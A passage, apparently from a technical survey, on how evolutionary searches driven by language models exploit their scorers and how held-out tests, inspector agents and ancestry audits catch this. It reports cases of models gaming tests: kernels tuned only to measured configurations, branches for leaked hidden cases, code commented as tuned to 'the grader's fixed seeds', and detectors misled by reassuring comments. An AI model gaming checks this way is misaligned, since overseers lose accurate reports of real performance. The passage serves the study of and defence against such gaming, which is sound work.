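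People have less work to do if a program does the scoring and they judge only the results that seem important. The mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues worked roughly like this. They looked at pictures and at the constructions the programs had produced, and rarely read the programs themselves, which could be more than a thousand lines long.

### What an exploit shows about the goal

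An exploit can show people a requirement that nobody had listed. When the courier firm's search returns plan C and a manager objects, the firm learns that the goal should include deliveries. To raise this earlier, the engineer would have had to think of undelivered parcels without seeing the plan. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues said that runs that seemed to be going well often turned out to be exploiting the scorer.

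The information about the intended goal comes from the manager's objection. The score of 59 looks like an ordinary improvement, so we learn nothing about the goal from the exploit unless someone examines the plan.

One objection is also consistent with many objectives. Suppose G is the fuel score minus k for each undelivered parcel. Rejecting plan C in favour of plan B means that 59 − 3k is less than 48, so k is more than about 3.7, but it doesn't show that k is 20. Rejecting plan D, the van that stays in the yard, shows only that k is more than 1.3, so rejecting the subtler exploit is more informative. To narrow the range further, the engineer could ask about a plan that leaves one parcel behind and saves 15 litres. If the managers accept it, k is less than 15.

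An exploit can reveal a missing requirement only if breaking that requirement improves the score. Dropping remote farms saves fuel, so a strong enough search will eventually do it. Suppose the managers also want the van back before dark, and the fuel-efficient routes happen to finish early. The search never breaks this requirement, so nobody learns that the score omits it. If the firm later buys an electric van that uses least energy at low speed, the best-scoring routes could finish after dark.

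Practitioners often add a rule after each exploit, but how much this helps depends on whether the rule captures the requirement or only blocks one way of violating it.

### Searching for the scorer itself

If a good scorer is hard to write, a second search could evolve one, but that search would need its own score, which would also have to be supplied.

*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve an evaluator, and then to evolve robot-control programs scored by that evaluator. One task was to move a tower of four cubes with a simulated robot arm, never placing a larger cube on a smaller one. The other was to put an apple in a microwave, switch the microwave on, and put some bread in the fridge. Complete success is easy to check in both tasks, but it is so rare at first that it gives the search almost no guidance.

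The evaluator is itself a program, which examines recorded attempts and returns a score with detailed feedback. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run one initial control program ten times and record the attempts.
2. Have a language model write eight evaluators, and apply each to those recordings.
3. Ask a language model ten times which evaluator is best, and keep the one with the most votes.
4. Generate eight variants of the winner and vote again, for five generations in total. Then fix the last winner and use it to evolve the control programs.

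With the evolved evaluator, the final control programs succeeded in 97% of attempts at the tower task and in all attempts at the household task. With a single evaluator that the language model had written in one go, they never succeeded at either. Across 54 selected programs for each task, the scores correlated with real success at 0.92 for the tower task and 0.87 for the household task.

The results are strong evidence that a better evaluator helped on these two tasks, although they rest on three runs per setting. They are weaker evidence that evolution is a good way to get one. The evolved evaluator came from 40 candidates and repeated votes, while the comparison used one unselected evaluator per run. Choosing the best of 40 independently written evaluators might have worked as well. Each run also tested only 120 new control programs, so the evaluator faced much less selection pressure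 than it would in a search with thousands of candidates.

The votes connect the evaluator to G, but they are also a proxy score. For example, a language model that prefers evaluators with detailed feedback could choose a detailed one that rewards the wrong thing. The judges saw how often the initial program succeeded, so they could reject an evaluator whose score was plainly too generous. But one program's success rate can't show whether an evaluator would rank better programs above worse ones.

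Sygkounas and colleagues describe two earlier systems that evolve reward functions. Eureka selects them by the performance of the policies they produce, and REvolve uses human feedback. Selecting by performance works if there is a reliable measure of success, as in the robot tasks, while human feedback works as far as people can see what matters. Both methods add information about G that the evolved reward function doesn't contain.

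If the courier firm evolved its scorer from recordings of last year's routes, the language-model judges would see only plans that deliver all 40 parcels. Each recorded plan would get the same score from a scorer that counts only fuel as from one that also penalises undelivered parcels. The judges could still choose the second scorer by reading its code, but only if they already knew that the firm is meant to deliver its parcels.

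## Held-out tests and how they fail

People can look for misoptimisation by taking a measurement that the search never receives as feedback. Suppose the courier firm evolves a route-planning program. It scores candidates on 20 past days and sets five other days aside. After the search, the firm compares the winner with its current planner on both sets. If the winner saves 12 litres a day on the 20 days but only 3 a day on the other five, most of the gain didn't carry over to the days it wasn't scored on.

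Write M′ = G + ξ′ for the held-out score. If the real improvement is equally large in both measurements, G cancels when we subtract one gain from the other:

(gain in M) − (gain in M′) = (gain in ξ) − (gain in ξ′)

If the score and the held-out test rise by different amounts, the search has raised one measure's discrepancy from the goal more than the other's. How much a held-out test can reveal depends on how much its errors differ from the scorer's and whether the search can adapt to the test in advance.

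### Hidden configurations for graphics programs

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran an audit of this kind on 22 tasks, 10 of them scientific simulations and 12 cryptographic calculations. Each task asks for a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. In each search, one of three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) rewrote a kernel for 10 to 15 rounds, and a (1+1) loop kept a new version only if its score rose. The score combined the kernel's speed on three configurations, such as three input sizes, and was zero if any output was wrong. Gallego hid one more configuration per task and measured the final kernel on it once, after the search.

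The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting version in the search's own measurements. On the hidden configuration, 16 of the 53 (30%) gave wrong outputs or failed to beat the starting version by 5%. No prompt had asked the models to exploit the score, and the task descriptions required kernels that work for any configuration.

Gallego sorts the causes into four grades, A to D, plus benign cases. Speeds in the table are multiples of the starting kernel's speed.

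| Cause | Number of wins | Example | Speed where measured | Speed where hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tuning only the measured case | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| B: wrong code that the search never ran | 2 | Lookup argument, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | wrong output |
| C: a branch for a leaked hidden case | 4 (all passed) | Keccak hash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| D: a method that suits only the measured data | 3 | Bucket sorting, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
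| Benign: no room for improvement | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The sumcheck task is a step in a cryptographic proof that multiplies several tables together. Every measured configuration had two tables, so Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for two tables and left a slow general path for any other number. It called the two-table case "the benchmark case". The hidden configuration had three tables, so it ran on the slow path.

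A kernel can have the same fault without such a branch. In another task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine that the measured configurations use three times per thread. The hidden configuration uses it 15 times, and there the new version overflowed the processor's fastest storage and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original. The hidden configuration does not appear in the model's recorded reasoning for any of the ten rounds.

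In the lookup task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a path for a second number system but got one constant slightly wrong. No measured configuration used that path, so the error did not affect the score during the search. GPT-5.5 wrote the same path correctly, and its kernel was 46 times as fast on the measured configurations and 27 times as fast on the hidden one.

The Keccak task description accidentally named the hidden configuration, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch for it. The hidden test therefore measured the speed of that branch instead of how well the kernel handled a configuration it wasn't written for.

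The bucket-sorting failure came from a change in the data. The measured data spread points evenly over many buckets, and Gemini's kernel gave each bucket to a single worker. In the hidden data, one bucket received about 38% of the traffic, so one worker handled all of it while the others waited.

The wave simulation was sound, but at the hidden size the old and new kernels both ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, so a real improvement could not show up there. The subtraction at the start of this section fails here because G could rise in one measurement and not in the other.

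The 30% rate therefore doesn't measure exploitation. It includes two benign cases and three kernels whose methods didn't suit other data, and it leaves out four kernels with a branch for a leaked configuration, because they passed. Most of the slowdowns were also small. Seven of the nine grade A kernels ran at 0.88 to 1.01 times the original speed on the hidden configuration, and only two were much slower.

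The grades are somewhat uncertain. A language model assigned them, and a second model that hadn't seen them agreed in 15 of 21 cases. Each pairing of task and model also had only one search. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus searches, the sumcheck kernel again slowed down on the hidden configuration, to 0.89, but through a different shortcut. One of the other two wins didn't recur.

### Removing the leak

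Three task descriptions named their hidden configurations. To test whether this had caused the special branches, Gallego reran those tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hidden configuration removed from it. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winners contained a branch for the hidden configuration. All four branches disappeared when the descriptions did not mention it.

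In the one new branch that appeared after the redaction, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for a range of hash lengths, including the hidden one. The hidden length was 32 bytes, a standard value that a model can know from public documents. GPT-5.5 tuned the code well for every length, and the kernel ran about 21 times as fast as the original on the hidden test.

The leak's effect on speed is less clear. Gemini's Keccak kernel was 14 times as fast as the original on the hidden configuration with the leak and 11 times as fast without it, so it could pass without the special branch. In a task from lattice cryptography, GPT-5.5's kernel reached 2.31 times the original speed on the hidden configuration with the leak and 0.68 times without it. Gallego concludes that the leak had concealed a failure. But the other two models did better without the leak. Gemini's kernel went from 0.54 to 2.17 times the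 original speed, and Opus's went from wrong outputs to 2.29 times. Across the three tasks, seven of nine kernels passed with the leak and eight of nine without it. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain any of these differences in speed.

### Six rules for hidden tests

Gallego draws six rules from the audit:

1. Check task descriptions for details of the hidden test.
2. Treat a hidden test as known if it comes from a short public list, because a model can write a branch for every item on the list. For open-ended quantities such as size, choose values that a model is unlikely to guess. Hidden grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide exposed kernels that had special paths only for powers of two.
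3. Don't rely on instructions. The sumcheck task forbade building configuration values into the code in advance. The winning kernel obeyed by reading the number of tables when it ran, and then branched on it.
4. Use automatic scans of the code only as a first filter. They find explicit branches, but not an overloaded multiplication routine or a slightly wrong constant.
5. Measure performance on the hidden test as well as correctness. Eight of the nine grade A kernels gave correct outputs there while running slower than the original.
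6. Report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate.

The evidence against relying on instructions is weaker than the rest because Gallego didn't run the tasks without the prohibition, which may have prevented cruder shortcuts.

### How a reused test wears out

Gallego used each hidden configuration only once. If a team checks a held-out test repeatedly and lets the results influence which candidates survive, the test gradually becomes part of the score. The field of adaptive data analysis studies this problem, which arises when people choose new questions about a data set after seeing earlier answers.

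Suppose a test has m cases drawn at random, the possible scores span a range of width B, and the search has received k bits of feedback from the test. With probability at least 1 − β, the test score overstates a candidate's average score on all cases of that kind by no more than an amount of order

B√((k + ln(1/β))/m)

For B = 1, β = 0.05 and m = 1,000, this is 0.11 after 10 bits and 0.45 after 200 bits, up to constants. The proof, a standard argument that Gallego adapts to program search, has three steps:

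1. If we fix the search's own random choices, its next candidate depends only on the feedback so far. With k bits of feedback, no more than 2^(k+1) candidates could ever appear, and this list is settled before anyone draws the test cases.
2. For any one candidate on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test overstates its average by r or more to e^(−2mr²/B²).
3. The chance that this happens to any candidate on the list is at most 2^(k+1) times as large. Setting that product equal to β and solving for r gives r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2m)).

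With these exact constants, the two figures become 0.07 and 0.27. The result holds for any search because it depends only on the amount of feedback. Accepting or rejecting an offspring gives one bit of feedback, while a full-precision score can give 64 bits.

This bound is far too loose to be useful for the kernel searches. With three measured configurations and ten decisions to accept or reject, the margin of error r is 1.33, although no score can exceed 1. Guaranteeing the score to within 0.1 would take about 530 configurations if the search receives only those decisions, or about 67,000 if it receives full-precision speeds, as it did here. However, the bound covers the worst case, and most of the measured gains did carry over.

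The bound also covers only errors from using a limited sample of cases. It compares M on the test with M on similar cases, so it does not cover any discrepancy that all those cases share.

### Programs that recognise the test

If candidates can recognise test cases, nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. Suppose the courier firm tests its planners on 48 random days, with each month equally likely, and planners can read the date. One candidate saves 10 litres on every January day and wastes 10 on every February day, so over many years it gains nothing. It beats the current planner on the test only if the test has more January days than February days, so a single comparison reveals whether it does.

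Five more comparisons do the same for the other pairs of months. The search can then build a planner that saves 10 litres in the more common month of each pair and wastes 10 in the other. This planner is no better than the current one in the long run, but on average it scores about 2.8 litres better on the test.

In general, if there are c equally likely kinds of case and a program can raise or lower its score by s on each, c/2 comparisons are enough to inflate the test score by at least (s/8)√(c/m) on average, provided m is at least 4c. In Gallego's simulations, the inflation was about 0.56s√(c/m). Since c is twice the number of bits, k, the inflation grows in proportion to √(k/m), as the bound does.

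Language models didn't need this procedure in the kernel tasks. Each kernel could read which configuration it was running on, and the feedback listed its speed on each configuration.

Unpredictable test cases make this harder. Gallego proves that a program that branches on particular values gains very little if the test draws from a wide range in which no single value is likely. A hidden input size drawn from 100,000 possible values is therefore a much safer test than a choice among a few cryptographic standards. But the proof doesn't cover programs that branch on ranges of values, or methods that suit a whole type of data. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, branching on single values produced about 2% of a reference level of inflation, while branching on equal bands of values produced 79%. The bucket-sorting kernel didn't branch on the configuration, so a wider choice of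 configurations wouldn't necessarily have exposed it.

### Making a test last longer

One remedy is to return less information. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a 2015 method for public leaderboards, announces a new best score only if it beats the old one by a set margin, and rounds the score it announces. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1. The announced score can then rise at most ten times, so 1,000 submissions yield fewer than 90 bits of feedback, compared with 1,000 bits if each one gets a yes or no. On a test with 1,000 cases and β = 0.05, the bound falls from 0.59 to 0.18. However, the Ladder doesn't report improvements smaller than 0.1.

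The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in the same year, compares each candidate's result on the ordinary data with its result on the held-out data. The search receives only the ordinary result unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it receives the held-out result with random noise added. The method therefore uses up the held-out data mainly when the search has begun to overfit, and a fixed budget limits how often that can happen.

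Fresh cases are better still if they are easy to produce. Suppose a search needs a yes or no on 200 candidates. Reusing the same 1,000 cases gives a bound of 0.27, while drawing 1,000 new ones for each candidate gives 0.06. But if the firm has only 1,000 cases in total, splitting them into 200 single-use sets of five is much worse than reusing them all, because the bound rises to 0.91.

A rotating test is a compromise that replaces the cases at intervals. Whenever the cases change, the team has to score the incumbent again, because a score from an easier set would keep better candidates from replacing it. Gallego mentions refreshing the hidden test between rounds but leaves it for later work. Rotation may improve the accuracy of the reported score more than it improves the search, since Hu and Tang found no extra real gain in a small trial of new questions.

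### Hiding the scorer's code

Test cases can also leak into a search that reads the scorer's code. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in three systems whose candidates come from coding agents, which are language models that can read files and run programs: CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four, and the researchers' own EvoTrias. The agents had to write a program that removes noise from a signal, and the scorer's code contained five fixed test signals.

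In one setting, the agents could read this code and their prompts encouraged them to. In the other, the prompts forbade it and software blocked access. Ai and colleagues ran each system three times in each setting. They scored the final programs on the original five signals, 25 new signals of the same five types, and 20 signals that included new types, new kinds of noise and different filter settings.

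| System | Scorer's code | Original signals | New signals, same types | New types and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | visible | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | visible | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | visible | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

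Access to the code raised the average score by 0.093 on the original signals, 0.052 on new signals of the same types, and 0.009 on the most varied set. Slightly more than half of the gain carried over to similar signals, but only about a tenth to the most varied set. A team that saw only the original scores would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

The programs' code fits this explanation. One program from the one-agent system with visible code had separate settings for different types of signal, and a comment in the code described these settings as tuned against "the grader's fixed seeds". The program scored 0.81 on the original signals and 0.69 on the varied set.

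However, hiding the code can also make results worse. On the varied signals, the one-agent system did better by 0.066 when it could read the code, while the other two each did worse by 0.020. With three runs per setting, differences as small as 0.020 could be chance. The code shows both the scoring rule and the signals it uses, and knowing the rule can help an agent write a better program. Ai and colleagues hid the rule and the signals together. Publishing all the code except the five signals might keep most of the benefit while preventing much of the overfitting, but they didn't test this.

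In a task to find the best packing of 26 circles in a square, the score changed by less than 1% when the code was shown. The goal is a single arrangement, which the scorer checks directly, so there are no other cases on which the result could fail.

### Gains that shrank on test data

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind met the same problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design, the attention probe, and tried about 2,500 others. It scored each on validation data, which are separate from the training data but still guide the choice of design.

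In the final comparison, the evolved probe had a weighted test error of 2.53%, against 3.53% for the attention probe. But the improvement on test data was smaller than the researchers had expected from the validation results. Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early gain partly to luck. The same design gives different results when training starts from different random weights, so the search selected for lucky starts as well as good designs. They reduced this noise by training each design several times.

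The test wasn't fully separate from the search either, because AlphaEvolve's score depended partly on some very long prompts, which the researchers otherwise reserved for the final evaluation. The evolved probe's largest improvement was on long prompts, where it missed 4.8% of the hidden attacks, while the attention probe missed 87.9%.

Kramár and colleagues doubt that this contaminated the results much, because the evolved design also performed strongly on another language model with other data. On that data, however, it did no better than the attention probe, so the check doesn't confirm the gain on long prompts. The probes that the researchers designed by hand are better evidence. Several of these missed about 5% or fewer of the same attacks, and the evolved design ended up with a similar structure.

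A single test figure can also hide losses. The search's score left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The evolved probe missed 11.3% of a test set of known jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the attention probe, even though the evolved probe had a lower overall test error. The loss would have been hidden if the team had reported only the weighted total.

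For future searches, Kramár and colleagues recommend a short run first. The team then looks at measurements that AlphaEvolve isn't optimising, works out why they lag behind the score, corrects the set-up and starts a longer run. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but the team's corrections let the held-out measurements influence the search. After a few cycles, the team needs a test it hasn't yet looked at. It also needs one if it runs ten searches and picks the one with the best held-out result, because selecting on that result makes it too high on average.

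### Errors that both measurements share

Suppose the courier firm's evolved planner skips three remote farms every day. It saves as much fuel on the five hidden days as on the 20 measured ones. The discrepancy between score and goal rises by the same amount on both sets of days, so the gap between the two gains is zero and the result looks reliable. Adding more hidden days would make it look even more reliable.

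Held-out cases can't reveal a fault in the scoring code if the same code scores them. In early runs by Kramár and colleagues, AlphaEvolve wrote prompts to get past a model's safeguards. Some prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scorer counted each missing reply as a success. It would have made the same mistake if those prompts had been tested on new attack requests. Held-out workloads would also have failed to expose the scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions if they went through the same faulty check.

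Testing on new questions may not reveal a learned scorer's errors if the same scorer is used for the test. A reward model that overrates long answers will overrate them on new questions too, so the higher scores will carry over to the test. A second reward model may share the mistake, as members of an ensemble can, so it is safer to check the answers another way, for instance by asking people to verify the facts in them.

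Even an independent test covers only what its designers chose to measure. Gallego's hidden configurations tested speed and correctness, so a kernel that was fast and correct but used twice as much electricity would have passed them all.

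## Inspecting the scorer, the candidates and their ancestry

Inspection can find faults that nobody has written a test for. For example, an engineer who reads a kernel's code might notice that it wastes electricity, even if the tests measure only speed and correctness. People can inspect the scorer before a run, the candidates during it and the winner's ancestry afterwards.

### Before the run: the scorer

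The 11 mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study described their problems in ordinary language, and an assistant wrote the starting program and the scoring function. Before an expensive run, they could try both in a sandbox and look at the scores and pictures. A critique agent, which was a language model prompted with a list of exploits the AlphaEvolve team had already seen, also checked the set-up.

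Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent caught common flaws, but new exploits still often appeared during the runs. A reviewer who works from known exploits will check for a list with a redefined length, like the one AlphaEvolve produced, only after somebody has met the first case, because a scorer that counts points with Python's ordinary length function contains no visible mistake. The scorer can prevent this exploit by copying the elements into a plain list and counting those.

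The evidence for the critique agent is weak. Bäuerle and colleagues had no comparison group, don't report how many flaws the agent caught or missed, and describe their tools as simple first attempts. Even a reliable agent would have to review the scorer repeatedly, because users keep changing it. One participant complained that asking the assistant to update a single function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code".

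### During the run: each new candidate

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program-evolution system that inspects every candidate before it can become a parent. A coding agent edits a copy of a parent program, and the scorer rates the result. A second agent then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper keeps flagged candidates out of the parent pool, whatever their score.

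The test task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each setting had two runs and a budget of 40 million tokens. The reviewer was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the cheaper of the two models that wrote programs. In half the settings, the agents could also look up earlier trials in a database.

| Model writing programs | Earlier trials | Reviewer | Candidates | Flagged | Highest score | Best valid score |
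|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | hidden | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | hidden | no | 452 | – | over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | visible | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | visible | no | 742 | – | over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | hidden | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | hidden | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |
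| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | visible | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | visible | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |

Without a reviewer, the stronger model produced scores above 10 billion. No real packing can score more than 2.88. The areas of the circles add up to at most 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 are equal, which gives √(26/π). A fixed upper limit on the score would therefore have caught these exploits without a second agent, though it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7. Ishibashi and colleagues used such a limit when they excluded scores above 3 from the last column.

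Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the reviewer improved the stronger model's search. The table doesn't support this, since the best valid score was never higher with the reviewer than without it. The stronger model also produced about a quarter fewer candidates from the same budget with the reviewer. The reviewer did provide a believable winner at the end of the run.

They report no error rates for the reviewer, so the percentages show how many candidates it flagged, some of which may have been sound. They also conclude that more capable models exploit scorers more often, but they tested only two models on one task. The weaker model also reviewed its own programs, so the reviewer could share its blind spots. However, the weaker model produced no impossible scores even without a reviewer.

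*Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trained models to do machine-learning tasks, reports the opposite pattern. Its smaller models were especially likely to exploit the score on difficult tasks. One submitted the sample answers in random order. A model may exploit a scorer because it is capable enough to find the flaw, or because its legitimate attempts score almost nothing.

### Why one missed exploit matters more in evolution

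An exploit that inspection misses can do more damage in an evolutionary search than in independent sampling, because the program containing it can become a parent and pass the exploit to its descendants. If a team draws 8,000 programs independently and later finds one missed exploit, it loses only that program, and the other 7,999 are unaffected.

An exploit could take over quickly under Vesper's settings. Vesper keeps at most five programs on each of its five islands. It picks a parent from the top fifth by score 70% of the time, and from the rest otherwise. The top fifth of five programs is a single program, so an exploit with the highest score would be the parent of about 70% of the new candidates on its island. After every 50 candidates, Vesper also copies top programs to neighbouring islands.

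The scheduling exploit multiplied this way in the runs that Oved and colleagues reran. In three runs, it filled the whole upper part of the archive, so they had to drop those runs from the corrected comparison.

### An inspector inside the loop

The search treats a rejected candidate like one with the lowest possible score. Adding an inspector therefore creates a new proxy score, which equals M for candidates that pass and minus infinity for those that don't. *Frontis-MA1* builds the inspector into the score explicitly. A language model, o3-mini, checks each program before it runs, and a program it judges to be an exploit gets −0.5 without running. Any exploit the inspector misses keeps its high score, so the inspector's mistakes become part of ξ.

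Suppose 100 of 8,000 candidates are exploits, all scoring higher than any sound program, and the inspector catches 99% of them. On average, one gets through, leaving about one exploit in 7,900 remaining candidates. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This is also the chance that an exploit ranks first, because every exploit outscores every sound program. To keep this chance below 5%, the inspector would have to catch about 99.95% of the exploits.

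The calculation is optimistic for evolution because the number of exploits isn't fixed at 100. If an exploit passes, its descendants are likely to pass for the same reason.

The same inspector can also reject sound candidates. If it flags 1% of the 7,900 sound ones, it rejects 79 along with 99 exploits, so 44% of the rejected programs are sound. These may include some of the most original programs, since unusual code is more likely to look suspicious.

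Real inspectors make systematic mistakes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined 34 coding-session records for each of several language models acting as detectors. The detectors did well when they quoted specific code, such as a hard-coded answer. They often dismissed degenerate solutions as poor engineering, even when given more explicit instructions. They also tended to clear a program if the user had accepted it or if the agent that wrote it seemed aware of what it was doing. A search could therefore learn to write reassuring comments, and a reviewer that sees the code without the comments would be harder to mislead in this way.

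Accuracy also varies with the setting. In *hacktrace* (2026), a detector based on a prompted language model scored 0.995 out of 1 on tasks where the tests were read-only, but only 0.672 where the model writing the code could edit them. A team that measured its inspector on tasks with read-only tests would greatly overestimate how well it works when the tests can be edited.

Adding safety to the score can fail in the same way. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the software that controls a coding model's instructions and tools. On the 30 tasks used for the search, the original software had a combined score of 46.7. One variant appeared to produce working code every time and block every attack, but this result was an artefact. In other runs, evolved agents had copied the pattern of crashes in the search tasks into their own code. The researchers therefore judge security on tasks that are not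 used for the search.

### A second inspection outside the loop

These problems are a reason to add a second inspector whose results the search never receives. If it catches 90% of exploits, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the chance that any of the 100 exploits passes both falls from 63% to about 10%. Two copies of the same language model with the same prompt would probably miss many of the same exploits. A better pair would be a model that reads the code and a program that recalculates the result by another method.

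The results of the second inspection, like those of a held-out test, can still leak into the search if the team keeps using them to correct the scorer.

People should also read the top candidates by hand. The 20 highest-scoring programs may all be copies of one exploit, so it is better to group programs by ancestry and read the best of each group. The size of a gain helps to decide where to look first. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as the standard version. The standard test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel could pass by detecting their shape and returning them unchanged. Anyone who knows what ReLU does could find that fault in a few minutes.

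### After the run: the ancestry of the winner

If the winner does badly on a held-out test, its ancestry can show where the fault began. The team traces the recorded parents back to the starting program and runs the held-out test on them to find the first step where the score rose but the held-out result did not. A binary search through 64 ancestors takes about six tests, provided the gap between the two measurements persists once it appears. The edit at that step may be only a few lines, even if the winner is a thousand lines long.

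*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an archive in which each coding agent is an edited version of an earlier one, so anyone can compare an agent with its parent. Many systems also show the language model several other programs, and the model can spread an exploit by copying it from one of them. The log should therefore include every program in the prompt as well as the official parent.

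*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. A language model stores intermediate results for every piece of text it reads, and the evolved programs decide which of these entries to delete to save memory. A program's score is the model's accuracy after the deletion. In one long run, the best program at iteration 1,073 scored 90.70 with 83% of the entries due for deletion. At iteration 1,264, a new best program scored 95.61, about the same as a model that deletes nothing.

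The new program deleted nothing because an edit had removed a few characters from the line that selects the top-ranked entries to keep. That line was in a section marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve, the software running the search, didn't enforce the marks, and its default prompt didn't mention them. Poudel and colleagues reported the earlier program from iteration 1,073 instead. They also added a check on the number of entries kept and proposed that OpenEvolve reject edits outside the permitted section. A team could test this rejection before a run by submitting a forbidden edit.

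The good program from iteration 1,073 and the exploit came from separate lines of descent. Tracing the exploit's parents would have shown where the fault entered but would not have led to the best sound program. The search had discarded that program, so the researchers needed a record of earlier incumbents as well as a family tree. They are cautious about the result because only one of three such runs finished.

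Once the team has found the faulty edit, it should remove the exploit and every descendant that still contains it. The team can identify these descendants by correcting the scorer and rescoring all of them. Repairing them may not recover much. Two earlier runs had produced programs with the same missing selection, and both programs scored 95.6. After the repair, they scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a fuller test that deleted 88% of the entries, while an existing method scored 69.2.

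A likely reason for the very low score is that the ranking no longer affected anything once the program kept every entry, so later edits could make the ranking worse without lowering the score. Restarting from a version that predates the exploit avoids this hidden damage.

Ancestry audits work best for sudden faults. If a kernel becomes slightly more specialised for the measured input sizes each round, the gap between its score and its held-out result grows gradually, and no single edit accounts for it.

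### When there is no program to read

An evolution strategy that tunes a language model produces new weights instead of readable code, so people have to inspect the model's behaviour.

One check is to test the model throughout the run on tasks that the score doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues detected forgetting this way while the training score looked stable. The team should choose these tests before the run and include tests of the abilities that users depend on.

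One can also measure how much the model's outputs have changed, using prompts from ordinary use as well as from the training task. The average KL divergence can hide a serious change. If 999 of 1,000 prompts have a divergence of zero and one has a divergence of 5, the average is only 0.005. Sorting the prompts by divergence and reading the answers at the top of the list would reveal that change immediately, and is the closest equivalent to reading the edit that changed a program.

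### Replaying a run from its seeds

The third check is to reconstruct the run from the seeds that Qiu and colleagues store in place of the noise. The algorithms in *ESSAM* (2026) show that the model's current weights, the seeds and the weight given to each candidate determine the model's next weights. An auditor who has the original model, the settings and a log of seeds and scores can therefore calculate every later version of the model.

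The log for a run of 1,000 generations with 30 candidates each holds 30,000 seed-score pairs, which take up about half a megabyte at 16 bytes per pair. Saving a seven-billion-parameter model after every generation would instead take about 14 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Replay also skips the slowest part of the original run, evaluating the candidates, because their scores are already in the log.

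The auditor can rebuild the model at any generation and run held-out tests on it. Under the same condition as before, a binary search over the generations finds where the score and the held-out result diverge in about ten tests. The auditor can then rebuild the 30 candidates from that generation and read the highest scorers' answers.

Removing the descendants of a candidate that exploited the score is harder in evolution strategies than in program evolution, because every later model descends from every earlier update. If the candidate was in generation 400, researchers can subtract its contribution from that update, but all later candidates were perturbed versions of a model that included it and would have scored differently without it. Researchers need to go back to the model before that update, correct the scorer and run the rest of the search again.

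A replay that ends with exactly the published weights proves that they follow from the recorded model, settings, seeds and scores, which rules out an unrecorded training step that changed the result. An exact match requires the same order of operations and numerical precision, since adding noise to a weight and subtracting it again can leave a small rounding error.

Replay uses the recorded scores as given, so to check that they are genuine, an auditor has to rebuild some candidates and score them again. Qiu and colleagues' candidates always choose the most probable next word, so a deterministic scorer should give the same result, except where different hardware resolves a near-tie between words differently. If 1% of the 30,000 scores were false, rescoring 300 at random would find at least one false score about 95% of the time. Somebody could also try many sets of seeds and record only the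 most convenient ones, so the seeds should come from a rule fixed before the run.

A perfect replay with genuine scores does not show whether M followed G. For example, if the scorer rewarded short wrong answers, the replay will reproduce a model that gives short wrong answers.

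## Limiting how hard and how far the search may go

Besides using tests and inspection to find misoptimisation after a search, a team can restrict the search so that it reaches fewer candidates that the scorer overrates. The team can stop the run early, choose a good candidate instead of the highest-scoring one, keep the search near its starting point, or add requirements. Each restriction gives up some real improvement and depends on something the team must know in advance.

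### Stopping early

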